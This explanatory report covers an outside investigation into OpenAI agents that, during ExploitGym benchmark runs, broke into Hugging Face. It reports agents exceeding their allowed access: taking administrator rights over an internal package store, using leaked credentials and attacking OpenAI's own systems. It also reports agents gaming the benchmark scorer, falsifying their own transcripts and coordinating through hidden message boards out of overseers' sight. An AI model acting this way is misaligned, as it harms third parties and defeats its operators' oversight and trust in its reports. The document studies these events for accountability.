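# METR and Redwood Research's six-day investigation inside OpenAI, July–August 2026

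## The attack on Hugging Face and the organisations that investigated it

Between 29 July and 16 August 2026, three outside researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices, over three visits, studying how the company's AI agents came to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI had invited them and gave them the records of about 1,300 agents. They published their 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own account.

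### Agents, transcripts and the test they were taking

An AI agent is one run of an AI model that works on a task by itself over many steps. The model writes a command, a computer carries it out and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next, sometimes for days. Before it acts, the model writes out its reasoning, which researchers call its chain of thought. A transcript records the reasoning, actions and results from one agent's run. Most of the transcripts in this case were very long, often many millions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), far more than three people could read in six days.

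The agents were taking ExploitGym (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that measures how well AI agents can turn a flaw in software into a working attack. For example, a program may crash when it opens a damaged file, but it can take an expert a long time to turn that crash into control over the computer, if anyone can do it at all. The benchmark uses 898 real flaws in everyday programs, in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and in the core of the Linux operating system. University researchers designed it, with feedback and some practical help from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

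In a task built around a video player, for example, the agent receives the program's source code, a file that makes it crash, and a short description of the bug responsible. A copy of the program runs on a separate machine, which also holds a flag, a piece of data generated for the test and stored where no ordinary user of the program could read it. The agent has to turn the crash into an attack that makes the program run the agent's own code, then retrieve the flag and submit it as proof of the break-in.

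In the published design, an agent needed more than a correct flag to pass. Wang and colleagues added a second check, in which another AI model reads the agent's transcript and judges whether the agent used the specified flaw or took an easier route. OpenAI's in-house scorer, the automatic process that decides whether an agent passed, checked only the flag. The agents did not know that OpenAI had left out the second check, and some that had found the ExploitGym paper online went to great lengths to get around it.

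The benchmark is hard. The best agent that Wang and colleagues tested, a version of Anthropic's Claude, solved 157 of the 898 tasks within two hours each, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120. In some tasks the specified flaw cannot be exploited, which the designers did not intend and could not always tell in advance. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets are impossible in this sense. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that before the incident, none of the company's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the tasks, or 22%. If both figures are right, models must have been getting the flags in some of the impossible tasks without using the specified flaw, which OpenAI's one-part scorer would have accepted.

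About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model", or HPIM ("Internal Model 1" in OpenAI's own summary). In its technical report, OpenAI describes the model as about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol and trained, among other things, to persist at a task and to collaborate with other agents. Only a small number of staff used it, and OpenAI never meant to release it. The other 5% or so of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking for these tests because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities.

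### The attack, from 7 to 13 July

OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but it let them install software from Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. All the agents shared this store, and agents in training runs had been leaving each other notes there since May. On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the store. By 4 July, their activity had overloaded it so badly that it went down. OpenAI's security staff investigated, closed the hole they had found and switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the notes. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

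The first runs in the investigators' data began that evening, at about 21:00 UTC, although their report elsewhere dates the start of the experiments to 8 July. By the next afternoon some agents had found a new way to leave messages in Artifactory. Late on 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task asked for help in a new channel, which became the main message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 that took part on the board, of which about 700 went on to join the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) puts the number that used the board in the thousands, which is too high.

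On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent got a Hugging Face server to return data that should have been private. Hundreds of agents then switched their efforts to Hugging Face, and by the afternoon one of them could run its own commands on the company's servers. Within half a day, according to OpenAI, agents had administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's internal systems. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped simultaneously, including all those that had been coordinating the attack. The investigators do not know why, but suspect that an outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

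The agents got inside on 11 July, but they had started trying earlier. According to the passages quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's own reconstruction covers some 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, with about two and a half days spent inside the company's systems.

### When OpenAI noticed

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack publicly, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July. The company said that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure, and that it did not know which model the system used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether any OpenAI data had been affected.

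On 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had ended the attack, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory credentials. By then agents had also broken into OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and the alert did not concern the attack on Hugging Face. On 20 July, staff following up the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. According to Willison's (2026) retelling in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this was when OpenAI understood that the two companies were looking at the same incident. OpenAI publicly acknowledged responsibility on 21 July.

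In that first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This is accurate about the alert of 19 July, but it leaves out how much Hugging Face contributed to linking the activity to the attack on it. An internal team had already seen agents using a message board in late May. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were already using Artifactory to pass messages, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The alert of 5 July revealed the administrator-level break-in, but the leaders handling it did not understand what the messages between agents meant, and the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

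### METR and Redwood Research

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. For most of its history it measured what agents can do. More recently it has also studied whether agents take actions no human intended, and whether anyone would notice. It has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

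Donations fund most of METR's work. The first large sum came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the initiative raised about $38 million for a joint programme with the research institute RAND, including about $17 million for METR. METR's website lists foundations, private donors and the UK government's AI Security Institute among its supporters, along with a small contract with the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept free use of the companies' models, as it did in this investigation. OpenAI paid no fee for the investigation.

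Redwood Research is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, best known for starting the field of "AI control", which looks for ways to monitor and restrain AI agents on the assumption that they may be working against the people who run them. That experience is useful for reading transcripts that the agents may have falsified. The public figures on its funding are old. According to EA Forum's *Redwood Research*, it had received more than $9.4 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy by July 2022, and nearly $1.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have also led to grants for METR.

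Wijk and Cotra worked for METR. Greenblatt was Redwood's chief scientist and took part under a contract with METR, whose website now lists him among its technical staff. So METR had a larger part in the work than Redwood, although both organisations put their names to the report.

### Who has published what

Anyone comparing accounts of the incident needs to keep their authors apart, because each had different evidence and a different stake in the matter.

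Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, disclosed it on 16 July and later published a long technical timeline, which Willison (2026) described on 28 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. The company worked from the traces the agents had left, which show in detail what happened on its servers, but OpenAI held the transcripts containing the agents' reasoning.

OpenAI has given several accounts of the attack. It added updates to its announcement of 21 July, and in early August its staff gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. The talk covered subjects that the METR and Redwood investigators were not asked to examine, such as the message boards in training since May and the break-in at OpenAI itself after 13 July. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, which is 37 pages long according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked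 Hugging Face* (2026), and a shorter summary for general readers. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check the key findings. It did so as an adviser rather than an independent source, since OpenAI names it among the experts retained to assist the company's outside lawyers.

The METR and Redwood report concentrates on the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. For some technical details of the break-in, the investigators relied on timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before it was published, and checking its claims was not part of their job. OpenAI drew on their findings when writing it. Agreement between the two August reports is weaker evidence than it looks, since both rest on records that OpenAI collected. The reports disagree about how many working credentials an agent found when it searched for Hugging Face credentials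 on 10 July. Wijk and colleagues write that it found two, while OpenAI puts the number at 14.

In the days after 21 July, the open questions were about the agents' thinking as much as about security holes. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), published on 24 July, quotes one question about how the model had rationalised its behaviour, and reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about the incident the day before. Hugging Face could not have explained the model's reasoning. OpenAI could, but it would have been judging its own models, safeguards and staff. Three outside investigators with access to the transcripts could read the reasoning without that interest in the result, and might come to a different view. They did so on at least one point. OpenAI's first announcement said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to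 steal the test's solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues to how the scorer worked.

In late July METR called on AI companies to systematically track incidents like the Hugging Face attack and to let independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. It had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers had acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted the independent researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. At OpenAI, however, the three investigators could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not HPIM, the model behind most of the attack, and their remit did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training.

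## What OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research agreed on 29 July

The three organisations reached their agreement on 29 July, one day after METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate incidents of this kind. OpenAI met some of METR's requests but did not grant access to the main model or to its training, the two requests that matter most for explaining why the agents behaved as they did. Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from Wijk and colleagues, who had OpenAI's permission from the start to outline them.

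### METR's proposal of 28 July

METR's post dealt with the "propensities" of AI agents, meaning what they tend to do rather than what they are able to do. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to begin by establishing the facts of the misbehaviour: which models took part, under what conditions, with which safeguards switched on, and how the agents' reasoning changed along the way. This first step would also cover whether the agents tried to deceive people, whether separate copies of a model colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

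METR then wanted investigators to look for the cause of the misbehaviour. Modern agents learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. METR wanted investigators to find out whether particular training runs had strengthened the misbehaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address its cause.

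This would take a lot of access. METR asked that investigators be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need interviews with staff and either complete transcripts or the environments in which the agents had worked. To study the training, they would have an AI model search the training data for similar incidents and count them. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggested ablations, experiments that remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

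METR acknowledged that all this could take weeks or months, and said that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner. It agreed with OpenAI on an investigation of this narrower kind. OpenAI announced the work on the day of the agreement as a "third-party assessment of the model behavior observed during the incident". The investigators started work in OpenAI's offices at 6:30 p.m. that day and were due to finish two days later.

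### The seven questions

The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions about the attack on Hugging Face. In substance, they were:

1. Which models took part between 26 June and 13 July? Was OpenAI already using them internally or only testing them, and were any of them never meant to become products?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were the agents' main actions, and in what order did they happen?
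4. What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change during the incident?
5. Did the agents take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did separate runs of the models collaborate to a significant extent, and how?
7. Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute to the misbehaviour?

Wijk and colleagues write that the first six closely resemble questions in METR's post. Most ask for a description of events, which is what transcripts are best suited to provide. The question about prompts turned out to be useful because OpenAI's own report did not answer it. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not include the specific prompt its researchers had given the agents.

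OpenAI added the question about ExploitGym. It was a reasonable question, since many of the benchmark's tasks are impossible and METR had itself wanted investigators to look at the conditions in which an incident arose. Oddly, though, the parties let the investigators ask whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour but not whether OpenAI's training had. Putting much of the blame on the test would have been convenient for OpenAI, because university researchers designed ExploitGym. But it would not have cleared the company, which chose how many agents to launch, how long they could run and how to score them.

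### What the agreement left out

Under the agreement, the investigators would not examine three topics from METR's post: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done more severe harm under different circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour and what might correct it. The parties also agreed to exclude everything else outside the seven questions, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security compromise extended, and how good OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies were.

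These limits kept the investigators from pursuing several leads. For instance, agents on the message board often carried out orders from other agents. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain this. They did not pursue this explanation because doing so would have meant examining the training. They also thought it likely that OpenAI's usual filters would have blocked many of the agents' actions, but assessing this was outside the scope of their investigation.

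The investigators also could not examine whether HPIM, the main model in the attack, had influenced OpenAI's products indirectly, for example by generating training data for other models. They could not assess whether agents had used the same message board to attack targets other than Hugging Face, a question that was still open when the parties agreed to the scope. On 28 July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services as part of the incident. Two of those accounts had played no part in breaking into Hugging Face.

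It is not clear who wanted each exclusion. Wijk and colleagues attribute the dates and the ExploitGym question to OpenAI, and say the parties agreed on the rest of the scope.

### The dates in scope

OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. It told the investigators that it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, the shared package store, that day. The investigators were also not asked to check whether this was the first time. OpenAI said it chose 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. This reason is better supported, because Hugging Face also reports cutting off the agents that day and the transcripts are consistent with this.

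The agreed dates span 18 days, but virtually all the transcripts the investigators saw came from the last seven. They saw only one from before 6 July, when OpenAI erased the old message board. They had requested that transcript, which belonged to the agent thought to have been the first to get administrator access. They saw no board messages from 26 June to 6 July and had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps. The lack of earlier material probably explains why Forlini gives the period as 7 to 13 July. Even the summary by Wijk and colleagues on Redwood's website calls those seven days the period that OpenAI had defined.

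Both dates make sense for studying the attack on Hugging Face, but less sense for studying how OpenAI's agents came to organise themselves against its wishes. Agents in training had been using unsanctioned message boards since May, so a start date based on administrator access leaves out the beginnings of the habit. The one early transcript shows a little of this, because in it the agent comes across a board that other agents had already set up. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but agents went on attacking OpenAI's own research systems until 19 July.

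### Access to records, staff and models

On access, the agreement compares with METR's proposal as follows.

| METR's proposal | The investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | Transcripts and board messages supplied by OpenAI; the investigators could request more |
| Interviews with staff | Yes |
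| Search the training data for similar incidents | No; training was out of scope |
| Retrain without parts of the data, for the deepest investigations | No; training was out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Two days planned, six in the end |

The investigators had no direct access to the relevant data on OpenAI's infrastructure. They described what they wanted, and OpenAI decided what to collect and share. OpenAI shared more data on several occasions, but the investigators still had to know what to ask for and then work out whether they had received all of it.

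They worked with the data only in OpenAI's offices but did some of the writing elsewhere, according to Cotra in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*. They received even their own partial draft through OpenAI, which sent it to their outside accounts the morning after the first visit. This made checking harder. Wijk and colleagues say in a footnote that they are not certain which agent had assigned the search for Hugging Face credentials, because they were away from the premises when they wrote that passage. The work was confidential while it lasted. When Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, interviewed Greenblatt during the investigation and argued that a conspiracy among AI agents would quickly fail, Greenblatt could not mention a counterexample he knew of.

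OpenAI met METR's proposal most fully on interviews. Over the three visits, the investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom they found forthcoming. They asked to interview people who were investigating the incident, and questioned them about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had put the datasets together.

OpenAI also gave METR and Redwood free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, worth roughly $400,000 over the six days. The model's hacking filters interfered at first because the records consisted largely of hacking, so OpenAI provided a version without those filters. It also raised the limit on how much text they could process, from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third.

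METR and Redwood Research could not use HPIM. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use the model either, and pointed to its public statement of 28 July: "we deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access."

Locking away a model that had just attacked another company was an understandable precaution, but it was OpenAI's own choice, so the fact that the restriction also applied to OpenAI's researchers does not show that access was impossible. OpenAI encrypted the model rather than deleting it, so it could presumably have restored HPIM and let the investigators run it on an isolated machine under supervision. Some readers suspected a commercial motive. One commenter on the report's announcement on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, wondered whether OpenAI mainly wanted to protect research secrets about the model. That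 is a guess, but it gets some support from OpenAI's removal of details about how it had trained and used HPIM from the report, citing intellectual property.

### What experiments on the model could have shown

The investigators had more than a thousand transcripts containing HPIM's reasoning, but they could not run HPIM. This limited what they could learn, because a transcript records only what one agent did in one situation and the reasons it wrote down. Those reasons are valuable evidence, but they may be incomplete, and they cannot show what the agent would have done under different conditions.

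*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that catching a model in a harmful act does not establish that it has harmful aims, because it may have acted for benign reasons. According to the post, researchers who have investigated worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. *Model Incrimination*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a procedure for investigating why a model acted as it did. Researchers first read the model's chain of thought to form hypotheses about what is driving its behaviour, then change the environment and check whether the behaviour changes as each hypothesis predicts. Because nobody has direct access to a model's true reasons, the paper looks for several independent experiments that support the same explanation.

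METR and Redwood could do the reading on an enormous scale, but without HPIM they could do very little of the testing. For example, the agents' most common stated motive for joining the attack was to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked. With access to HPIM, the investigators could have put fresh copies of the model in the same position and told half of them, truthfully, that the scorer checked only the flag. If those copies stopped targeting Hugging Face, that would be good evidence that the stated motive was the real one. If they carried on anyway, there was another cause, perhaps a habit learned in training or a readiness to follow other agents. The investigators could also have tested the effect of removing the other agents' messages, or of giving each agent an easy way to report a problem to a human.

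Fresh runs would also have solved a statistical problem. The 700 or so attackers all read the same message board and reacted to the same discoveries, so for working out causes they are closer to one event than to 700 separate ones. Copies run in isolation from each other would have given independent results.

OpenAI's question about the benchmark, for example, is about a cause. Forlini reports that OpenAI found 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the hardest 22% of the benchmark, which fits the idea that impossible tasks push agents towards cheating. But OpenAI also found that the agents behaved worst when they had a possibly impossible task together with a lot of time and a large allowance of tokens for reasoning. An experiment could vary the difficulty and the allowance separately to show how much each contributed, which is hard to tell from the records of a single incident.

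No number of transcripts could show whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. To find out, someone would have to create those circumstances and observe what the agents did.

Experiments also have weaknesses. A model may behave differently if it notices that it is being tested, and recreating the whole incident would have taken hundreds of agents and several days. Retraining a model without part of its data would take even more work. But restarting HPIM from the moment an agent first found the message board would have taken far fewer resources, and might have been feasible in a short investigation. GPT-5.6 Sol would have been a poor substitute for HPIM, because the traits that needed explaining were HPIM's trained persistence and readiness to collaborate.

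### The dispute over the scope

One LessWrong commenter was glad that OpenAI had allowed an investigation at all, but called the team "way too small" and the scope far too narrow. The commenter mainly complained that nobody from outside had investigated what the agents did to OpenAI itself.

This was arguably the more serious event. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's account, in which agents gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure and reached credentials for several internal systems. An AI company depends on systems like these to contain its agents, so losing control of the systems could be worse than a break-in elsewhere. On the podcast, Patel told Cotra that this seemed to him the most concerning part of the story. Cotra answered that the investigators knew about it only from OpenAI's report.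 The report suggested to her that the agents had acted conspicuously and that OpenAI had stopped them quickly, but she did not know what that level of access would have let the agents do.

The end date also weakened the evidence about the period in scope. OpenAI copied the contents of the message board on 20 July, by which time agents had held administrator rights over machines running Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had significantly altered the messages, but they had no transcripts from those last days to check. They also found no case of an agent successfully rewriting earlier parts of its transcript, but Cotra writes in a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that the investigators cannot rule out that agents managed this after 13 July.

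A commenter writing as lumpenspace went further, arguing that the agents' coordination was already under way when the agreed period began, so the investigators should have asked to include its origins and publicly withdrawn if OpenAI refused. This is partly unfair, because the investigators had the transcript of the agent that started the main July board, could follow how that board grew, and were open about the limits of their scope. But lumpenspace is right that the July transcripts are not enough to explain why so many agents started using a message board as soon as they found one; that would require looking at May and June.

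Wijk and colleagues believe there is great value in bringing in outsiders as early as they were. OpenAI was still investigating the incident when they arrived, and its understanding kept changing alongside theirs. They also knew little when they agreed the scope. Cotra writes that she had assumed a few agents had broken out separately, or that a single agent had started several helpers. OpenAI first described the message boards in training, and the later break-in at its own offices' research systems, in its Black Hat talk on 5 August. If they had negotiated longer for a broader scope, they might well have arrived after OpenAI had settled on its own version of events.

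This explains the narrow scope in July better than the same scope in August. By the third visit, on 15 August, OpenAI had already discussed the excluded events in public, so it could hardly have left them out to keep them secret. Another LessWrong commenter pointed out in OpenAI's defence that it had invited the investigators back twice when their first access proved insufficient. The return visits greatly improved the evidence and gave the investigators many more transcripts, but the investigation still covered the same few days and the same seven questions.

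The best defence of the narrow scope is probably the amount of work involved. Three people with $400,000 worth of AI assistance spent six days on roughly one week of activity and still ran out of time to read much of what several of their searches had found. If OpenAI had added May, June and the days after 13 July, the same team would have understood all of it less well. The complaints about the team's size and the scope are therefore linked, because a broader investigation would have needed more people and more time, or a second team to investigate the break-in at OpenAI.

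## The first two visits: selected transcripts and a measured gap

The investigators needed to know how much of the attack their transcripts covered before they could answer the seven questions. They could not tell on the first visit, but on the second they devised a test, which OpenAI then repeated on a larger scale. The result suggested that the transcripts held only about 30% of the relevant activity.

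### Two days with partial records

On the evening of 29 July the investigators had about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and about 150,000 reconstructed entries from the message board. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that they saw at once that the incident was far larger than they had expected, and had to rethink their plans. They asked for more data, and OpenAI gave them about 200 more selected transcripts and the full dump of the board, which had eight times as many entries as the first set. The dump reached them late on 31 July, and they left at 10 p.m. that night.

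In the meantime they had analysis agents (AI agents that read transcripts for them) build tools for navigating the transcripts, with notes marking the key events. They also had an analysis agent check between 10 and 30 randomly chosen transcripts for a few kinds of behaviour, such as agents admitting that the attack was outside their task, or trying to deceive people. Wijk and colleagues mention some other checks from this visit that they "no longer recall".

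Checks this small can miss a lot. A behaviour absent from 10 random transcripts could still occur in up to about 28% of the set, at 95% confidence. With 30 transcripts, the limit falls to about 11%.

The investigators interviewed about eight of the nine OpenAI researchers on this visit, so their later interviews must mostly have been with the same people. Several researchers told them about the message boards that agents had been setting up since May. OpenAI staff also described their own automated search of the transcripts for severe deception, which was unfinished and had so far found nothing notable.

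One of the staff's impressions, that agents seldom reasoned about hiding from humans, matched what the investigators later found. This is only mild support, because OpenAI's researchers had presumably formed their view from much the same records. They were more useful for explaining how the company had put the datasets together, which only insiders could do.

The investigators did not yet have a good enough explanation when they sent OpenAI their first draft on 1 August. They wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they had had very little time with the full dump and were unsure how OpenAI had built the datasets and what was missing from them.

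### How OpenAI had chosen the transcripts

On the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, OpenAI said it had found the roughly 285 transcripts by searching for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps". These included mentions of the message board, Hugging Face's web address and internal systems, and the vulnerabilities the agents had used. Another indicator was a rented cloud machine that agents had taken over and used as a base for the attack. Wijk and colleagues leave out some of the search terms because they would identify outside companies that nobody had publicly linked to the incident.

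OpenAI's staff needed to find attackers quickly, and this was a sensible way to do so. But a set chosen this way cannot show how common a behaviour was, because the search terms largely determine which kinds of agent it includes.

By the final count, about 700 of 1,200 agents on the board, or 58%, had joined the attack. In a set of transcripts chosen only for mentioning Hugging Face, the share would be close to 100% whatever the true figure was, because the search would miss most agents that ignored the attack and worked on something else.

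The same problem affects behaviours unrelated to the search terms. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 10% of the 700 attackers tried to falsify their transcripts and 40% of the other 500 agents did. The true rate for the whole board is 22.5%, but a set containing only attackers gives 10%. If the percentages are swapped, the true rate is 27.5% and the set gives 40%. Adding more attackers to the set does not help, and nobody looking only at the set could tell whether its figure was too high or too low.

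The search probably also favoured agents that ran longer, since they wrote more and had more chances to use one of the terms. For their quick checks, the investigators picked transcripts at random from the 285, which gives a fair picture of that set but does not remove these biases.

A single selected transcript can still prove that something happened, for example that an agent knew the attack was outside its task and carried on anyway. The investigators understood this kind of reasoning better on the second visit. They had much more trouble understanding activity that involved many agents at once. For instance, they kept seeing "PHASEONE" in messages and took it for a phase of some large project, but it was part of an agent's name and usually referred to an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to others. They were also unsure whether each name on the board belonged to a single agent.

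The investigators could see agents telling each other to hold, go ahead or stop, but Cotra said on the podcast that they did not know whether these instructions had any practical effect or were a sort of play-acting. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, writes that until almost the end of the investigation they were missing parts of the story they now consider key.

### The proposal of 3 August

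On the night of 3 August, two days before the second visit, the investigators sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for broader datasets that would give them more assurance that they had seen all the activity relevant to the attack. They described this as optional and were also happy to continue with the existing datasets, which would be faster, as long as they could clearly describe what might be missing.

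OpenAI said that reconstructing and sharing everything the investigators had asked for would take substantial extra time, and instead invited them back to ask about the data they already had.

It is hard to blame OpenAI for accepting an option the investigators had offered. Its point about time is also plausible, since even the fuller set it supplied in mid-August was narrower than the one in the proposal. But according to Greenblatt, the investigators did not learn until the third visit that agents had successfully falsified entries in their own transcripts. If they had published after the second visit, as this choice allowed, they would have left out one of their most important findings.

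### What was in the message board dump

The dump was a useful check on the transcripts because it did not depend on anyone's choice of search terms. The agents had written their messages as the names of folders they created in one part of Artifactory. The messages look clipped because folder names have a length limit. OpenAI's copy of this part of Artifactory held about 20 million files and folders.

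The agents nearly always began a message with the letters "zz". The tool they used to read the store listed names in reverse alphabetical order, so these letters put messages at the top. This prefix also made the messages easy for the investigators to find, because only about 1.2 million of the 20 million entries had it.

The investigators worked directly with only those 1.2 million entries. They examined the other 18.8 million with an OpenAI researcher and concluded that these did not look like deliberate communication. Most were by-products of cheating, left for example by agents trying to reach web pages about cybersecurity tests. Based on a random sample that GPT-5.6 Sol selected, Wijk and colleagues believe that more than 90% of the 18.8 million were related to cheating. From a first look, they thought that less than 5% came from ordinary use of the store.

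The 1.2 million entries contain far fewer messages than that, because agents had to cut each file they shared into pieces short enough to fit into folder names, and each piece became a separate entry. A file took up about 180 entries on average.

To reassemble the files, the investigators looked for groups of entries whose names began the same way and were numbered in sequence. They put each group in order, tried to decode it and checked whether the result was a valid file. This recovered 4,489 files. Another 1,366 groups were clearly files but had missing or damaged pieces. Most of the decoded files were compressed archives, and the investigators opened only a small fraction of them, so most of the material that agents shared as files remains unread.

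They sorted the ordinary messages mainly by their opening words. A message beginning with "ASK" after the two letters counted as a question, for example, and one beginning with "HOLD" as coordination. The final counts for the whole dump were:

| Type of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Pieces of files (5,855 files) | 1,048,169 |
| Information and ideas | 37,597 |
| Questions and requests | 19,327 |
| Results | 6,753 |
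| Coordination | 3,854 |
| Automated logs | 3,146 |
| Unsorted, probably mostly pieces of files | 81,751 |

Wijk and colleagues report about 63,000 ordinary messages, but the five types in the table add up to about 70,700. The smaller figure seems to leave out coordination messages and automated logs. For 7 to 13 July, the other three types total 63,363, exactly the number they publish for messages with meaningful content. If coordination messages and logs count too, the agents sent about 75,400 messages and files in those seven days. The report's headline figure of "over 70,000" is therefore correct and slightly conservative.

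This sorting was quick and easy to repeat, but fairly crude. Analysis agents wrote most of the search patterns, and the investigators checked samples of the results but did not review every pattern in detail. A message's opening word also showed its type but not which project it concerned. Many messages made little sense unless the investigators knew what the sender and reader had been doing, which they had to learn from the transcripts.

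The dump also left out some communication. The agents' first July message board was in a different part of Artifactory, and they used other parts too. OpenAI estimates that the dump covers at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through Artifactory. The estimate fits what the investigators saw, although they did not check it carefully. Some agents also exchanged files through an outside service or through datasets on Hugging Face. Judging by the transcripts, these other channels carried only a small minority of the relevant communication.

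### Working out when things happened

Each transcript listed an agent's actions in order but included only approximate start and end times for the run. OpenAI said it could not recover times for individual actions with the time and computing power available. The investigators could therefore follow a single agent's work, but they could not easily compare timing across hundreds of agents to see which had found something first and which had copied it.

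On the second visit the investigators found a way around this. Agents often saw the real time while working, for instance when they ran the date command or got a website reply that included the time. Many agents could see such replies only because they had got onto the internet. An analysis agent wrote a program to find these moments. In some cases the investigators also used the time of an agent's first post on the message board.

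They then assumed that an agent's steps were evenly spaced between one clock reading and the next. For example, if an agent saw a clock at 10:00 and again at 10:20, with 40 steps in between, the method put the tenth step at 10:05. These estimates can be wrong because a ten-minute command counts the same as a one-second command. For steps before the first reading or after the last, the method continued the trend if at least four nearby readings fitted a straight line. Otherwise it used the approximate start or end time of the run.

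The investigators tested the method on about 139,000 clock readings, removing one at a time, estimating it from the readings around it and comparing the estimate with the real time. The median error was about 12 seconds. About 90% of the estimates were within a minute of the real time and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours.

The method is probably less accurate than these figures suggest. Clock readings tend to come in clusters, so most of the readings in the test had another one close by. The test is therefore a poor measure of accuracy in long stretches without a clock reading or at the beginnings and ends of transcripts, where Wijk and colleagues warn that some times may be off by hours.

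OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. For ten of these, the agent had seen a clock, and the investigators' times were right to within a few seconds. The other ten fell between two clock readings, and the investigators' estimates were right to within a few minutes. This check is better evidence in one respect, because the correct times came from OpenAI's systems rather than the transcripts. But it covered only ten estimates, and none came from before the first clock reading or after the last, where the method is weakest.

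Errors of a few minutes hardly matter for an hourly chart of activity, but they matter more for working out who did something first. In one case the investigators' analysis had an agent falsifying part of its transcript before the message board existed. They think this is wrong, and that either the time was far off, the transcript was out of order or the agent had not falsified anything. They substantially revised the method on the third visit, and the published accuracy figures probably describe the revised version.

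### Tracing messages to their authors

Once the investigators had the full dump, they could measure how complete their transcripts were. In a method they called message tracing, they took random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. If they had transcripts of every agent on the board, they should have been able to find the author of nearly every message, and if they had only half of the activity, about half of the authors.

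The test works because the dump and the transcripts are separate records of the same events. However, it can't detect that an agent is missing from the transcripts if that agent read the board but never posted, because such an agent leaves no messages to trace.

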